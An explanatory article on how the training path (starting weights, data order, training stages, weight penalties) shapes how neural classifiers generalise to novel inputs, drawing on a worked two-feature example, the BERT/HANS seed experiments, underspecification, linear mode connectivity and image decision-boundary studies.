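# How training history determines a learned classifier's generalisation to novel inputs

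## What it means for a classifier to depend on its training path

A classifier assigns inputs to categories. For example, a spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a medical program sorts X-rays by whether they show a fracture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions that use many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a score. Developers train these networks rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. They collect examples, people label each one with the correct category, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels.

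Some of the inputs a classifier receives after training differ in kind from everything in its training data. Its answers on these novel inputs may follow from the training data alone, or they may also depend on the training path. The training path is everything about how training went except which examples it used, including the initial weights, the order of the data, the sequence of training stages and the point at which training stopped. Path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's behaviour, especially on novel inputs, varies with the training path.

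The training path matters in practice for two kinds of system that sort text by harmfulness. A filter, such as the toxicity filters on comment pages, gives each text a score, and whoever runs it hides or blocks texts that score above a threshold. A chat model has no output for harmfulness, but by refusing some requests and answering the rest, it in effect sorts them into two categories. Both kinds usually start from a language model that developers train first at length on a large general body of text (pretraining) and then more briefly on a specific task or behaviour (fine-tuning), so the weights at the start of the harmfulness training already depend on earlier training.

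The training procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, for instance as the mean squared difference. At each step, the computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a few examples at a time. A single number, the seed, fixes a training run's random choices, usually the starting weights and the order of the data.

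A classifier's decision boundary is the line, in the space of possible inputs, where its answer changes from one category to another. Training forces this line to run between the harmful and the harmless examples, but does not determine where it runs in regions that contain no examples, and a finite collection always leaves such regions. The freedom is very large when a network has more weights than examples. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, note that the weight settings which fit *n* examples exactly with *m* weights typically form a surface of *m* − *n* dimensions, and that settings on this surface can generalise in drastically different ways. Something other than the data must therefore determine which of these settings training reaches. This is usually called inductive bias, and Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and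 Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, count the starting weights among its sources, alongside the design of the network.

### A classifier with two features

A model small enough to solve on paper shows how the starting weights can decide a novel case. Let feature 1 be "contains violent words" and feature 2 "asks for help to hurt someone", each with the value 1 if true and −1 if false. The model computes

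score = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and calls a text harmful if the score is above 0. The training data consist of two inputs: (1, 1), a violently worded request for help to hurt someone, with the label +1 for harmful, and (−1, −1), a mild and harmless request, with the label −1.

The error is w1 + w2 − 1 on the harmful example and −(w1 + w2 − 1) on the harmless one. The mean squared loss is therefore (w1 + w2 − 1)², which is zero for any pair of weights that add up to 1. The loss has the same slope, 2(w1 + w2 − 1), with respect to each weight, so gradient descent always moves both weights by the same amount. Their sum goes to 1, and their difference, w1 − w2, stays at its starting value.

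If the weights (w1, w2) start at (0.6, 0), their sum is 0.4 short of the target, so training adds 0.2 to each and ends at (0.8, 0.2). The novel input "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" is encoded as (1, −1) because it contains a violent word but is harmless. Its score is w1 − w2, which training left unchanged at 0.6.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Loss on the training data | Score of (1, −1) |
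|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | +0.6 |
| (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | −0.6 |

The three classifiers are indistinguishable on the training data but differ on the request about the frozen program. One flags it, one lets it through, and the third has its boundary exactly on that point. Each classifier gives the opposite score to the mirror-image input (−1, 1), a politely worded request for help to hurt someone, so the one that flags the frozen program request lets this one through. More training would not change these results, because the loss and its slope are already zero.

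A start like (0.6, 0) could come from an earlier stage of training. Suppose the developer had first trained the model on forum posts that request nothing, so that feature 2 is 0 throughout, with the label +1 for posts with violent words and −1 for the others. The loss in that stage is (w1 − 1)², which does not depend on w2. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, w1 goes to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 in four steps, and w2 stays at 0. If the developer stops there, the harmfulness training begins almost exactly at (0.6, 0). A first stage on requests in a language that the list of violent words does not cover would have feature 1 at 0 throughout, and would lead in the same way to (0, 0.6). If the forum-post stage had run to its end, at (1, 0), the model would already have fitted the harmfulness data perfectly, so the second stage would have changed nothing, and the frozen program would have scored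 +1, as high as the harmful training example.

For linear models with squared loss and a small enough step size, Azizan and Hassibi prove that SGD converges to the weights closest to its starting point that fit the training data, whether training cycles through the examples or draws them at random. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) reports that, in a suitable set-up, a very wide neural network gives nearly the same outputs as a model that is linear in its weights, on both training data and new inputs, and that this linear model also ends at the fitting solution closest to its start. Practical networks often move much further from their starting weights than this theory assumes, so the theory gives a reason to expect the starting weights to influence the final network, but doesn't estimate how much.

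### What a weight penalty does

Developers often add a charge for large weights to the loss, under the name of weight decay or L2 regularisation. With a penalty of strength L the loss of the two-feature model becomes

(w1 + w2 − 1)² + L(w1² + w2²).

At any minimum, both slopes must be zero: w1 + w2 − 1 + L·w1 = 0 and w1 + w2 − 1 + L·w2 = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives L(w1 − w2) = 0, so for any positive L the two weights must be equal. Substituting this back gives w1 = w2 = 1/(2 + L). There is now only one minimum, so with enough training the weights reach it from any starting point, and the result no longer depends on the training path.

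Removing a starting difference between the weights can take many more steps than fitting the data. With L = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, each step cuts the distance between the sum of the weights and its final value by 42 per cent, but cuts the difference between the weights by only 2 per cent. After ten steps the model fits the data about as well as it ever will, but a starting difference of 0.6 has only fallen to 0.49. It takes about a hundred steps to fall to 0.08. A developer who stopped at step ten could not tell from the training loss that so much of the difference remained. In the limit the classifiers agree but are still not right, because they all give the frozen program a score of 0, which assigns it to neither class.

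The same thing happens on a larger scale in image networks. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the typical size of the random starting weights. With plain SGD, small steps and no penalty, every version exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on fresh images ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this spread. A penalty removed the spread only when it was strong enough. With larger steps, a penalty strength of 0.001 left a spread of 17.4 percentage points, and 0.005 left less than one. A well-tuned standard recipe with a penalty and varied training images brought the spread to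 zero.

Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, also reduced the spread, to 4.3 points, without a penalty. So Das and colleagues treat dependence on the starting weights as a property of the whole training recipe, which seems right. Their evidence is limited because they varied the size of the starting weights, which is a larger change than a new seed, and compared average accuracies on images from the same source as the training data. Two networks with the same accuracy can still classify particular inputs differently. The two-feature loss has a single minimum once the penalty is added, but the loss of a network with several layers can have many separate minima even with the penalty, and then nothing guarantees that all starts reach the same one.

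### Data, order and random choices

People who say that a model "depends on its training" may mean any of several things, and the two-feature model keeps them apart.

Changing the data means changing which examples the model trains on. Suppose we add the frozen program to the training set with the label −1. The weights must now satisfy w1 − w2 = −1 as well as w1 + w2 = 1. Only (0, 1) satisfies both, and training reaches it from all three starting points. The new classifier differs from the old ones because of the data, not the path. In experiments on training stages, a model that went through the forum-post stage differs from one that did not in both path and data, so comparing them cannot show which of the two made the difference.

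To isolate the effect of order, we can give both runs the same examples, in a four-step forum-post stage and two rounds of harmfulness training, with each round continued until the loss is zero. If the posts come first, the final difference between the weights is 0.59. If they come between the two rounds, they move the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.80, 0.50), and the last round lowers them to (0.65, 0.35), a difference of 0.30. The frozen program therefore scores 0.59 in one run and 0.30 in the other, even though both runs have the same start, examples and final stage. This does not contradict the theorem of Azizan and Hassibi, which concerns training that keeps returning to every example until it fits them all, whereas training in stages drops the old examples when the new ones arrive.

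In a network with curved loss, the order of single examples can matter too. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a network learned arithmetic modulo 9,973 from 0.3 per cent of the possible inputs. With the usual random shuffling, it reached 0.30 per cent accuracy on the remaining inputs after 5,000 passes. Two fixed orderings of the same examples brought it to 99.5 per cent in fewer than 700 passes. The result comes from a single-author preprint and used deliberate orderings on a task with a rigid mathematical structure. It is evidence that order can have a large effect, but it is hardly evidence about the effect of an ordinary shuffle.

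Random choices are the third factor. If a seed draws both starting weights independently from a bell curve around zero, w1 − w2 is as likely to be positive as negative, and two seeds will give the frozen program different labels half the time. In a real training run the seed usually sets the data order as well, so a comparison of seeds mixes two causes. Separating them requires varying the starting weights with the data order fixed, then varying the data order with the starting weights fixed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this with a small language model of 160 million weights, tracking which kinds of text contributed most at each phase of pretraining. The broad course was the same under both changes, with perhaps slightly more variation from data order than from starting weights.

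Training history can also persist in the optimiser. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so two runs with identical weights and identical remaining data can still diverge if these averages differ. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises experiment reports for often omitting whether the averages were reset between training phases.

### High and low path dependence

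AI safety researchers have used the term "path dependence" since 2022. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Earlier that year, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger contrasted high and low path dependence as two plausible pictures of how machine learning works.

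Under high path dependence, small changes in training can greatly change how the final model generalises. What the model learns early, including its circuits (parts of the network that carry out a particular computation), varies between runs and persists to the end. Predicting the final model therefore requires working out what it learned first and what that made easier or harder to learn next. Under low path dependence, runs end with similar models whatever the order of learning, and late training often replaces early circuits with better ones. One can then predict the final model from general biases of the training procedure, such as a bias toward simple solutions, without tracing the order of learning.

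Hebbar and Hubinger divide path dependence into two measurable questions. The first, consistency between runs, is how well one training run predicts the final model of another with slightly different settings. The second, consistency over time, is how well a model's properties in the middle of training predict those of the finished model. Placing training procedures on a single scale from high to low path dependence requires assuming that when one kind of consistency is higher, the other is lower. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true.

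In the two-feature model, consistency over time and consistency across runs often conflict. Without a penalty, the difference w1 − w2 halfway through training predicts the final difference perfectly, but runs from different starts disagree. With a penalty and long training, the runs agree, but the halfway value is misleading. The conflict is not inevitable, because if every run starts at (0, 0), both kinds of consistency are perfect with or without a penalty. An experimenter therefore has reason to report the two separately. Consistency over time also has a practical use, because a developer who examines a half-trained chat model for bad generalisation learns something about the finished model only if the relevant properties persist.

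Commenters on the post used "path dependence" in two senses. One reader was willing to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because training results replicate so well. Another replied with an example of a small two-layer network trained on toy data. Applying a certain kind of weight penalty for the first 100 steps and then removing it led to a different decision boundary than training without any penalty, and the difference persisted for at least 5,000 further steps. This reader argued that even if all but one in a thousand trillion random starts led to the same result, a simple intervention like this could still lead to a different one. The first reader did not dispute this but declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference for the starts that actually occur.

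The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two senses call for different experiments. Rerunning a recipe with new random seeds tests how much its randomness matters, but not how a different earlier stage would have changed the result. A chat model's developer could rerun the same stages a hundred times and get matching decision boundaries, even if their position depends on the stage before last. The wider sense, which counts the sequence of stages as part of the path, is more useful for harmfulness classifiers because developers choose those stages and can change them.

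Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning. He thought some training procedures are probably highly path-dependent and others not, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk added that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence, because a single pair of diverging runs is enough to show dependence, while showing its absence would require two models to be equivalent on practically all inputs.

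### Counting disagreements

Consistency between runs needs a number. The simplest is disagreement, the probability that two runs label an input differently when someone draws the input at random from a chosen distribution P:

D(f, g; P) = the probability, for x drawn from P, that f(x) ≠ g(x).

Disagreement between two runs can be computed without knowing the right answers, which is useful for novel inputs, where the right answer may be in doubt. It compares only the labels, not the scores. The two runs in which the forum posts came at different points have zero disagreement on the frozen program, since 0.59 and 0.30 both mean "harmful".

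The disagreement between two classifiers depends heavily on the choice of P. The classifiers with final weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have a disagreement of 0 on the training inputs. Their disagreement is 0.5 if all four combinations of the two features are equally common. If only two inputs in a hundred are mixed, it is 0.02, and a test on ordinary traffic would make the two look nearly interchangeable.

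Two classifiers can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so D is never larger than the sum of their error rates. Two filters that are each 98 per cent accurate may differ on anything from none to 4 per cent of inputs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) reports an experiment in which only the order of training differed. Pairs of small networks started from identical weights and learned to read handwritten digits, one learning 0 to 4 first and then 5 to 9, the other the reverse. The optimiser's running averages were then reset, and both networks trained on the same mixture of all ten digits in the same sequence, with no weight penalty. After 10,000 steps of this shared training, the average accuracies were 98.6 and 98.5 per cent, but the two networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.7 per cent of images. If both figures come from the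 same test images, the error rates allow at most 2.9 per cent disagreement, so the two networks' mistakes were almost entirely different.

Longer training did not reduce disagreement, which stood at 2.9 per cent after 50,000 common steps in a separate set of five pairs. A small change in design did seem to reduce it. When Mutlu replaced the function that each unit applies to its input with a close variant, disagreement after 50,000 steps fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent, again in only five pairs. All of these images came from the same source as the training data, where the examples constrain the boundary most tightly and high accuracy limits how much two classifiers can disagree. That limit disappears on novel inputs, where accuracy may be far lower or there may be no agreed answer to measure it against.

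## One hundred fine-tunings of the same language model

In Mutlu's digit experiment, two networks with the same training data disagreed on fewer than 3 per cent of images from a familiar source. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger disagreement on novel inputs in an experiment on language. They fine-tuned one pretrained model, BERT, 100 times on the same examples and changed only the seed. Google released BERT in 2018 after pretraining it to fill in words missing from a large body of text. The task was natural language inference, in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The training examples came from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres. In one of them, the premise "Finally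 she turned back to him" entails the hypothesis "She turned to him".

A small new layer on top of BERT turned its output into one of the three labels. Each run used new random starting weights for this layer and a new random order for the examples, while BERT's own weights always started from the same pretrained values. Training then adjusted all the weights in three passes through the data.

The 100 classifiers behaved very similarly on MNLI pairs outside their training set. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and any two of them gave the same label to an average of 93.1 per cent of the pairs. All 100 labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

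### Sentences that separate inference from word overlap

The same classifiers then sorted sentence pairs from HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had built to catch classifiers that rely on shortcuts. The main shortcut is word overlap: answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Take this pair:

- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
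- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

All the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so the overlap rule gives "entailment". But the visitor is the doctor in the premise and the lawyer in the hypothesis, so the first can be true while the second is false. The correct label is therefore "not entailment", which in HANS covers both contradiction and neutral. For the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer", the overlap rule and real inference both give "entailment", so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the classifier follows.

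When the overlap rule applies to a pair in MNLI, it usually gives the right answer. In the training set, 2,158 pairs fit the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't ("I don't care", "I care"), so a classifier could handle them with a separate rule about the word "not". The data therefore give only a little evidence against the overlap rule.

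HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts. The subsequence rule accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The constituent rule accepts any complete grammatical unit, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each of the three shortcuts, half the pairs are true entailments.

| Test pairs | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
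|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, fresh pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS overlap, entailment correct | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS subsequence, entailment correct | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| HANS constituent, entailment correct | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| HANS overlap, entailment wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| HANS subsequence, entailment wrong | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS constituent, entailment wrong | 3% | 24% | 13% |

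Accuracy varied most on pairs with overlapping words where entailment is the wrong label. Among these, accuracy on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, such as the doctor and lawyer pair, ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19. On pairs such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" and "The artists saw the manager", it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The worst run labelled every swapped pair an entailment, while the best did so for only a third of them, so the disagreement D between these two classifiers is 0.66 on swapped pairs. The average D on MNLI was 0.07. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap, because HANS has 1,000 pairs for each sentence template, enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points.

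Every run made the same error on one type of passive sentence. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", the classifiers nearly always answered "entailment", which is wrong, and none scored above 4 per cent on such passives.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many separate minima which training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. They propose two remedies, models with stronger built-in preferences and training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. The second has some support. The paper that introduced HANS reports that adding HANS-like pairs to the training data made the failures less severe. Similarly, the two-feature model labelled the frozen program correctly once that program was in its training set.

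### What such a test can and cannot establish

An experimenter can apply this design to other classifiers by choosing two rules that agree on nearly all the training data, training many classifiers, and testing them on inputs where the rules give opposite answers. For the harmfulness model, the two features would be the rules, and the request about the frozen program would be a test input.

The test proves path dependence, as Kirk's single diverging pair would, and also shows how the runs differ, which a count of disagreements would not. A classifier could score well on the swapped pairs by always rejecting entailment, so HANS includes matched entailments as a check. All 100 runs scored at least 93 per cent on overlapping pairs where entailment was correct.

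The method can detect only the rules that the experimenter thought of, so a classifier that passes may be using some third rule that happens to give the right answers. A run that scores 40 per cent follows neither rule consistently, but the score does not show what it does follow. The size of the gap also depends on the experimenter's choice of test inputs. HANS consists of generated sentences selected to be difficult, so a D of 0.66 on swapped pairs does not mean that two such classifiers would often differ in ordinary use.

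### Underspecification

The following year, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, gave the problem a general name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training recipe underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on fresh data from the training source. The usual check on a new classifier is its accuracy on such data, which gives no basis for choosing among them.

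They contrast underspecification with a more familiar kind of failure, in which the wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. For example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so retraining with a new seed would be expected to produce the same defect, whereas defects caused by underspecification vary with the seed. The failure of all 100 BERT classifiers on passives could come from the data, the network's design or the pretrained weights that they shared, but the variation on swapped pairs must come from whatever differed between the runs.

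The group repeated the inference experiment with a larger version of BERT, which has 340 million weights. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on fresh MNLI pairs from the training genres stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent across all 100 classifiers. HANS accuracy again varied widely, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected it. A developer could not have found the classifiers that did better on HANS by picking those with the highest MNLI accuracy. The rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07.

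The same models also differed in their use of gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned them to score how similar two sentences are, then compared how similar they rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The preference for "woman" or "man" had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each occupation in some runs, but only 0.3 in others. Performance on the ordinary test hardly varied, at 0.87 to 0.90. A run's accuracy was only weakly related to its reliance on stereotypes, so the classifiers did not need the stereotypes to be accurate. The outlook is therefore better than for the ink marks, because a developer who tests for the defect can select against it with little loss of accuracy.

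### Starting weights or data order

McCoy and colleagues changed starting weights and data order together. To separate their effects, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT on four tasks, pairing every set of starting weights with every data order. They used 25 sets of weights and 25 orders on three of the tasks, and 15 of each on the fourth, for a total of 2,100 runs. They varied only the starting weights of the new top layer, which make up 0.0006 per cent of the total.

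Starting weights and the order of the training examples contributed about equally to the variation in scores. On a paraphrase task scored from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across all runs was 0.061. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same starting weights but different orders, and 0.059 among runs with the same order but different starting weights. Results on the other tasks were similar.

These figures also suggest that the two factors interact. If they had contributed independently and equally, holding one fixed would have reduced the standard deviation to about 0.043. It barely fell, so most of the variation seems to come from particular combinations of starting weights and order, or from randomness that neither seed controlled. Part of the reason is that some runs on the three smaller tasks failed, scoring about the same as a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

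Dodge and colleagues also found that some sets of starting weights did well on several tasks. One ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. Their significance tests compare the best and worst seeds, chosen after the results were known, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. All of their scores come from ordinary validation data, so the experiment shows how the two factors affect performance on familiar inputs, but not whether they are equally important on novel ones.

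An experiment with images isolates the effect of data order on generalisation to novel inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image networks to decide whether two shapes in a picture are the same, then tested them on other kinds of object, such as handwritten characters and photographs. The best model was fine-tuned on random squiggles. Four of its five runs were nearly perfect on all the new kinds of object, and the fifth did much worse on all of them. The next best model, which had a different design and was fine-tuned on handwritten characters, showed the same split, with two poor runs out of five.

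All runs in these experiments started from the same weights, so Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to how training grouped and ordered the examples. Five runs are too few to estimate how often a poor one occurs, but they show that an ordinary shuffle can determine whether a network learns a general notion of sameness. LeDoux's work could not show this because it used deliberately chosen orderings.

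### Straight lines between trained models

If the 100 BERT classifiers ended in separate minima, it should be possible to detect the separation in the loss. One way is to draw a straight line between the weights of two trained models, wA and wB, and measure the loss along it. The points on the line are

w(a) = a·wA + (1 − a)·wB, for a from 0 to 1.

At a = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in the two models. The two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low all the way along. If it rises in between, there is a barrier, and its height is the largest value of

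L(w(a)) − [a·L(wA) + (1 − a)·L(wB)],

the amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at the two ends.

Neither linear connectivity nor similar generalisation guarantees the other. In the two-feature model, the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) give opposite labels to the frozen program. The weights at every point between them also add up to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line and there is no barrier. Conversely, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and has a loss of (uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but the loss rises from 0 to 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether barriers coincide with differences in generalisation in a real network.

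*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) took the original 100 BERT classifiers and compared the five that scored best on the overlap pairs of HANS with the five that scored worst. Models within each group were linearly connected, but the lines between the groups crossed a barrier of higher loss. This loss was measured on ordinary MNLI pairs, so loss on familiar inputs was enough to reveal a difference in how the models classified novel ones.

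They then sorted all the classifiers into two groups, using only the barriers between them. (Their measure takes the highest barrier on any part of the line, so a bump in the middle of a long slope still counts.) Group membership predicted accuracy on the overlap pairs much better than did the sharpness of the minimum, which researchers have often linked to poor generalisation. The smaller group treated sentences as unordered bags of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but its members tended to make errors by using the constituent shortcut instead. They could misclassify pairs with a premise such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" even when they correctly handled a swapped subject and object.

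Classifiers for two other tasks, spotting duplicate questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, also fell into groups, although the outliers were extremely rare on the grammar task. Juneja and colleagues tracked the duplicate-question classifiers through training. Classifiers near the edge of the poorer group sometimes drifted into the better one, but those near its centre moved further in, so training them for longer would probably not have helped. In Hebbar and Hubinger's terms, consistency was low between runs but high over time, so a developer could discard an unpromising run early.

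The groups correspond closely but not exactly to how the classifiers generalise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later described the splits by HANS score and by connectivity as essentially equivalent, which is a stronger claim than the original evidence supports. Juneja and colleagues report that classifiers near the boundary of the better group behaved slightly like classifiers in the other group, and that the groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. A barrier may therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy on familiar inputs.

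### Predicting the rule from inside the network

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied whether a developer can tell which rule a classifier has learned without any novel inputs to test it on. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's chat models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

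The two rules classify the string "())(" differently. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because, by the third bracket, there are two closing brackets and only one opening one. Every string in the training set satisfied both rules or neither, which makes the design cleaner than that of MNLI, with its 261 exceptions.

All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On 1,000 strings that separate the two rules, 24 per cent of the networks followed the counting rule on every string, and 10 per cent followed the nesting rule on at least 90 per cent of strings. The number of layers and the strength of the weight penalty influenced the results most. The penalty made runs more alike, as it did in the two-feature model, but it moved networks with one or three layers toward the counting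 rule and those with two layers toward the nesting rule.

The seed also affected accuracy on the separating strings. For each design, Li and colleagues crossed five sets of starting weights with three data orders, and compared the effects of changing only the weights or only the order. The effects were about the same size. In many cases accuracy differed by at least ten percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. Accuracy on familiar strings was unaffected. This extends the result of Dodge and colleagues to novel inputs, though only for very small networks.

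Eighteen of the single-layer networks, all trained without a penalty, followed neither rule on the novel strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, where it would have failed often. Other single-layer networks seemed to behave the same way for part of their training and then stop. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the finished network suppresses it on familiar inputs but not on novel ones. If they are right, a classifier can retain behaviour from earlier in its training that ordinary tests do not reveal.

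To predict which rule a network would follow, they looked at its attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. On familiar strings, some heads distinguished the positions where too many brackets had closed from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the separating strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

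A harder test is to predict the behaviour of networks that were not used to fit the predictor. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Random held-out networks | Held-out depth and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
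| Depth, width and penalty only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks with familiar settings, the settings alone were the best predictor. For a new combination of depth and penalty, the settings were almost useless, but the internal signs still had some predictive value. In a second experiment, 79 larger networks that differed essentially only in their random seed learned to turn English statements into questions. The corresponding head predicted their behaviour on novel sentences with a score of 0.76, which is well above guessing but would still give a developer many wrong forecasts.

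The heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, but they did not always cause it to. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of head followed the rule less, as expected, but networks with another type followed it more. So a head can reliably indicate that a network follows a rule while reducing how much it does so, and a developer who removed the head to change the behaviour might get the opposite of what they wanted.

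### Small models and artificial tests

These gaps may appear because the models are small and the tests are artificial. Bracket strings are very unlike the inputs to a harmfulness filter, and HANS sentences come from templates.

Studies before 2019 had found large differences between runs on synthetic tasks that deliberately left out certain examples. The differences also appeared with MNLI, a standard collection that nobody designed to be ambiguous. They can appear on test inputs that don't come from templates, too. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network for detecting diabetic eye disease ten times and tested it on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more between runs on the new camera than on the familiar ones, by a margin that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A similar test with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy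 varied more within some skin types than overall, but the excess looked like more than noise for only one of them.

Results on photographs partly support the sceptic. The same group fine-tuned a large image network 30 times and tested it on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Average accuracy was 52 per cent, with a standard deviation between runs of half a percentage point. Yet two runs disagreed on 25 per cent of the photographs, compared with 9 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same types of object. The unusual positions and settings made the classifiers disagree much more often about individual photographs, but did not make some classifiers much more accurate than others. Differences of 60 points in accuracy seem to arise only when a test concentrates on a single point of ambiguity. Disagreement about individual inputs still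 matters to users, because whether a filter blocks someone's harmless request can depend on which fine-tuning run produced the filter.

Evidence on whether larger models vary less between fine-tunings is mixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares 1,000 fine-tunings each of the smaller and the larger BERT on the paraphrase task. After a correction for the noise of a finite test set, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model was therefore less consistent, but the data set was small, fine-tuning the larger BERT on it is known to be unstable, and the test inputs were familiar. Li and colleagues expect scale to reduce the effect of random variation without removing it. The largest language model in these experiments has 340 million weights, far fewer than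 current chat models. The experiments therefore show that seeds can change how a classifier treats novel inputs, but not how large the effect is in models as large as those.

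## Image classifiers that agree across training runs

The strongest evidence that different ordinary training runs produce much the same classifier comes from image networks. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) plots the decision boundaries of networks that differ only in their random seed and shows that the boundaries are similar.

### Decision boundaries on a plane

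The networks sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions and nobody can draw all of it. Somepalli and colleagues drew flat slices. They picked three training images, x1, x2 and x3, and took the plane of points

x1 + a(x2 − x1) + b(x3 − x1).

The three images are at (a, b) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other points are pixel-by-pixel mixtures of them. The point (0.5, 0), for example, is an even blend of the first two. The network labels a grid of points in a rectangle around the three images. Each label has its own colour, so the decision boundaries appear where two colours meet.

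The plane has to pass through real images to show the boundaries between classes. On planes through images with shuffled pixels, the networks gave nearly every point the same label. The paper also proves that if a network's output changes gradually with its input, the output must be almost constant over most of the input space, so a randomly placed plane would show hardly any boundary.

To score reproducibility, Somepalli and colleagues counted the share of points on a plane that two runs labelled alike, and averaged it over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. The score is therefore 1 − D, where D is the disagreement on points drawn from such planes. These are the results for networks trained with SGD:

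| Network | Reproducibility | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

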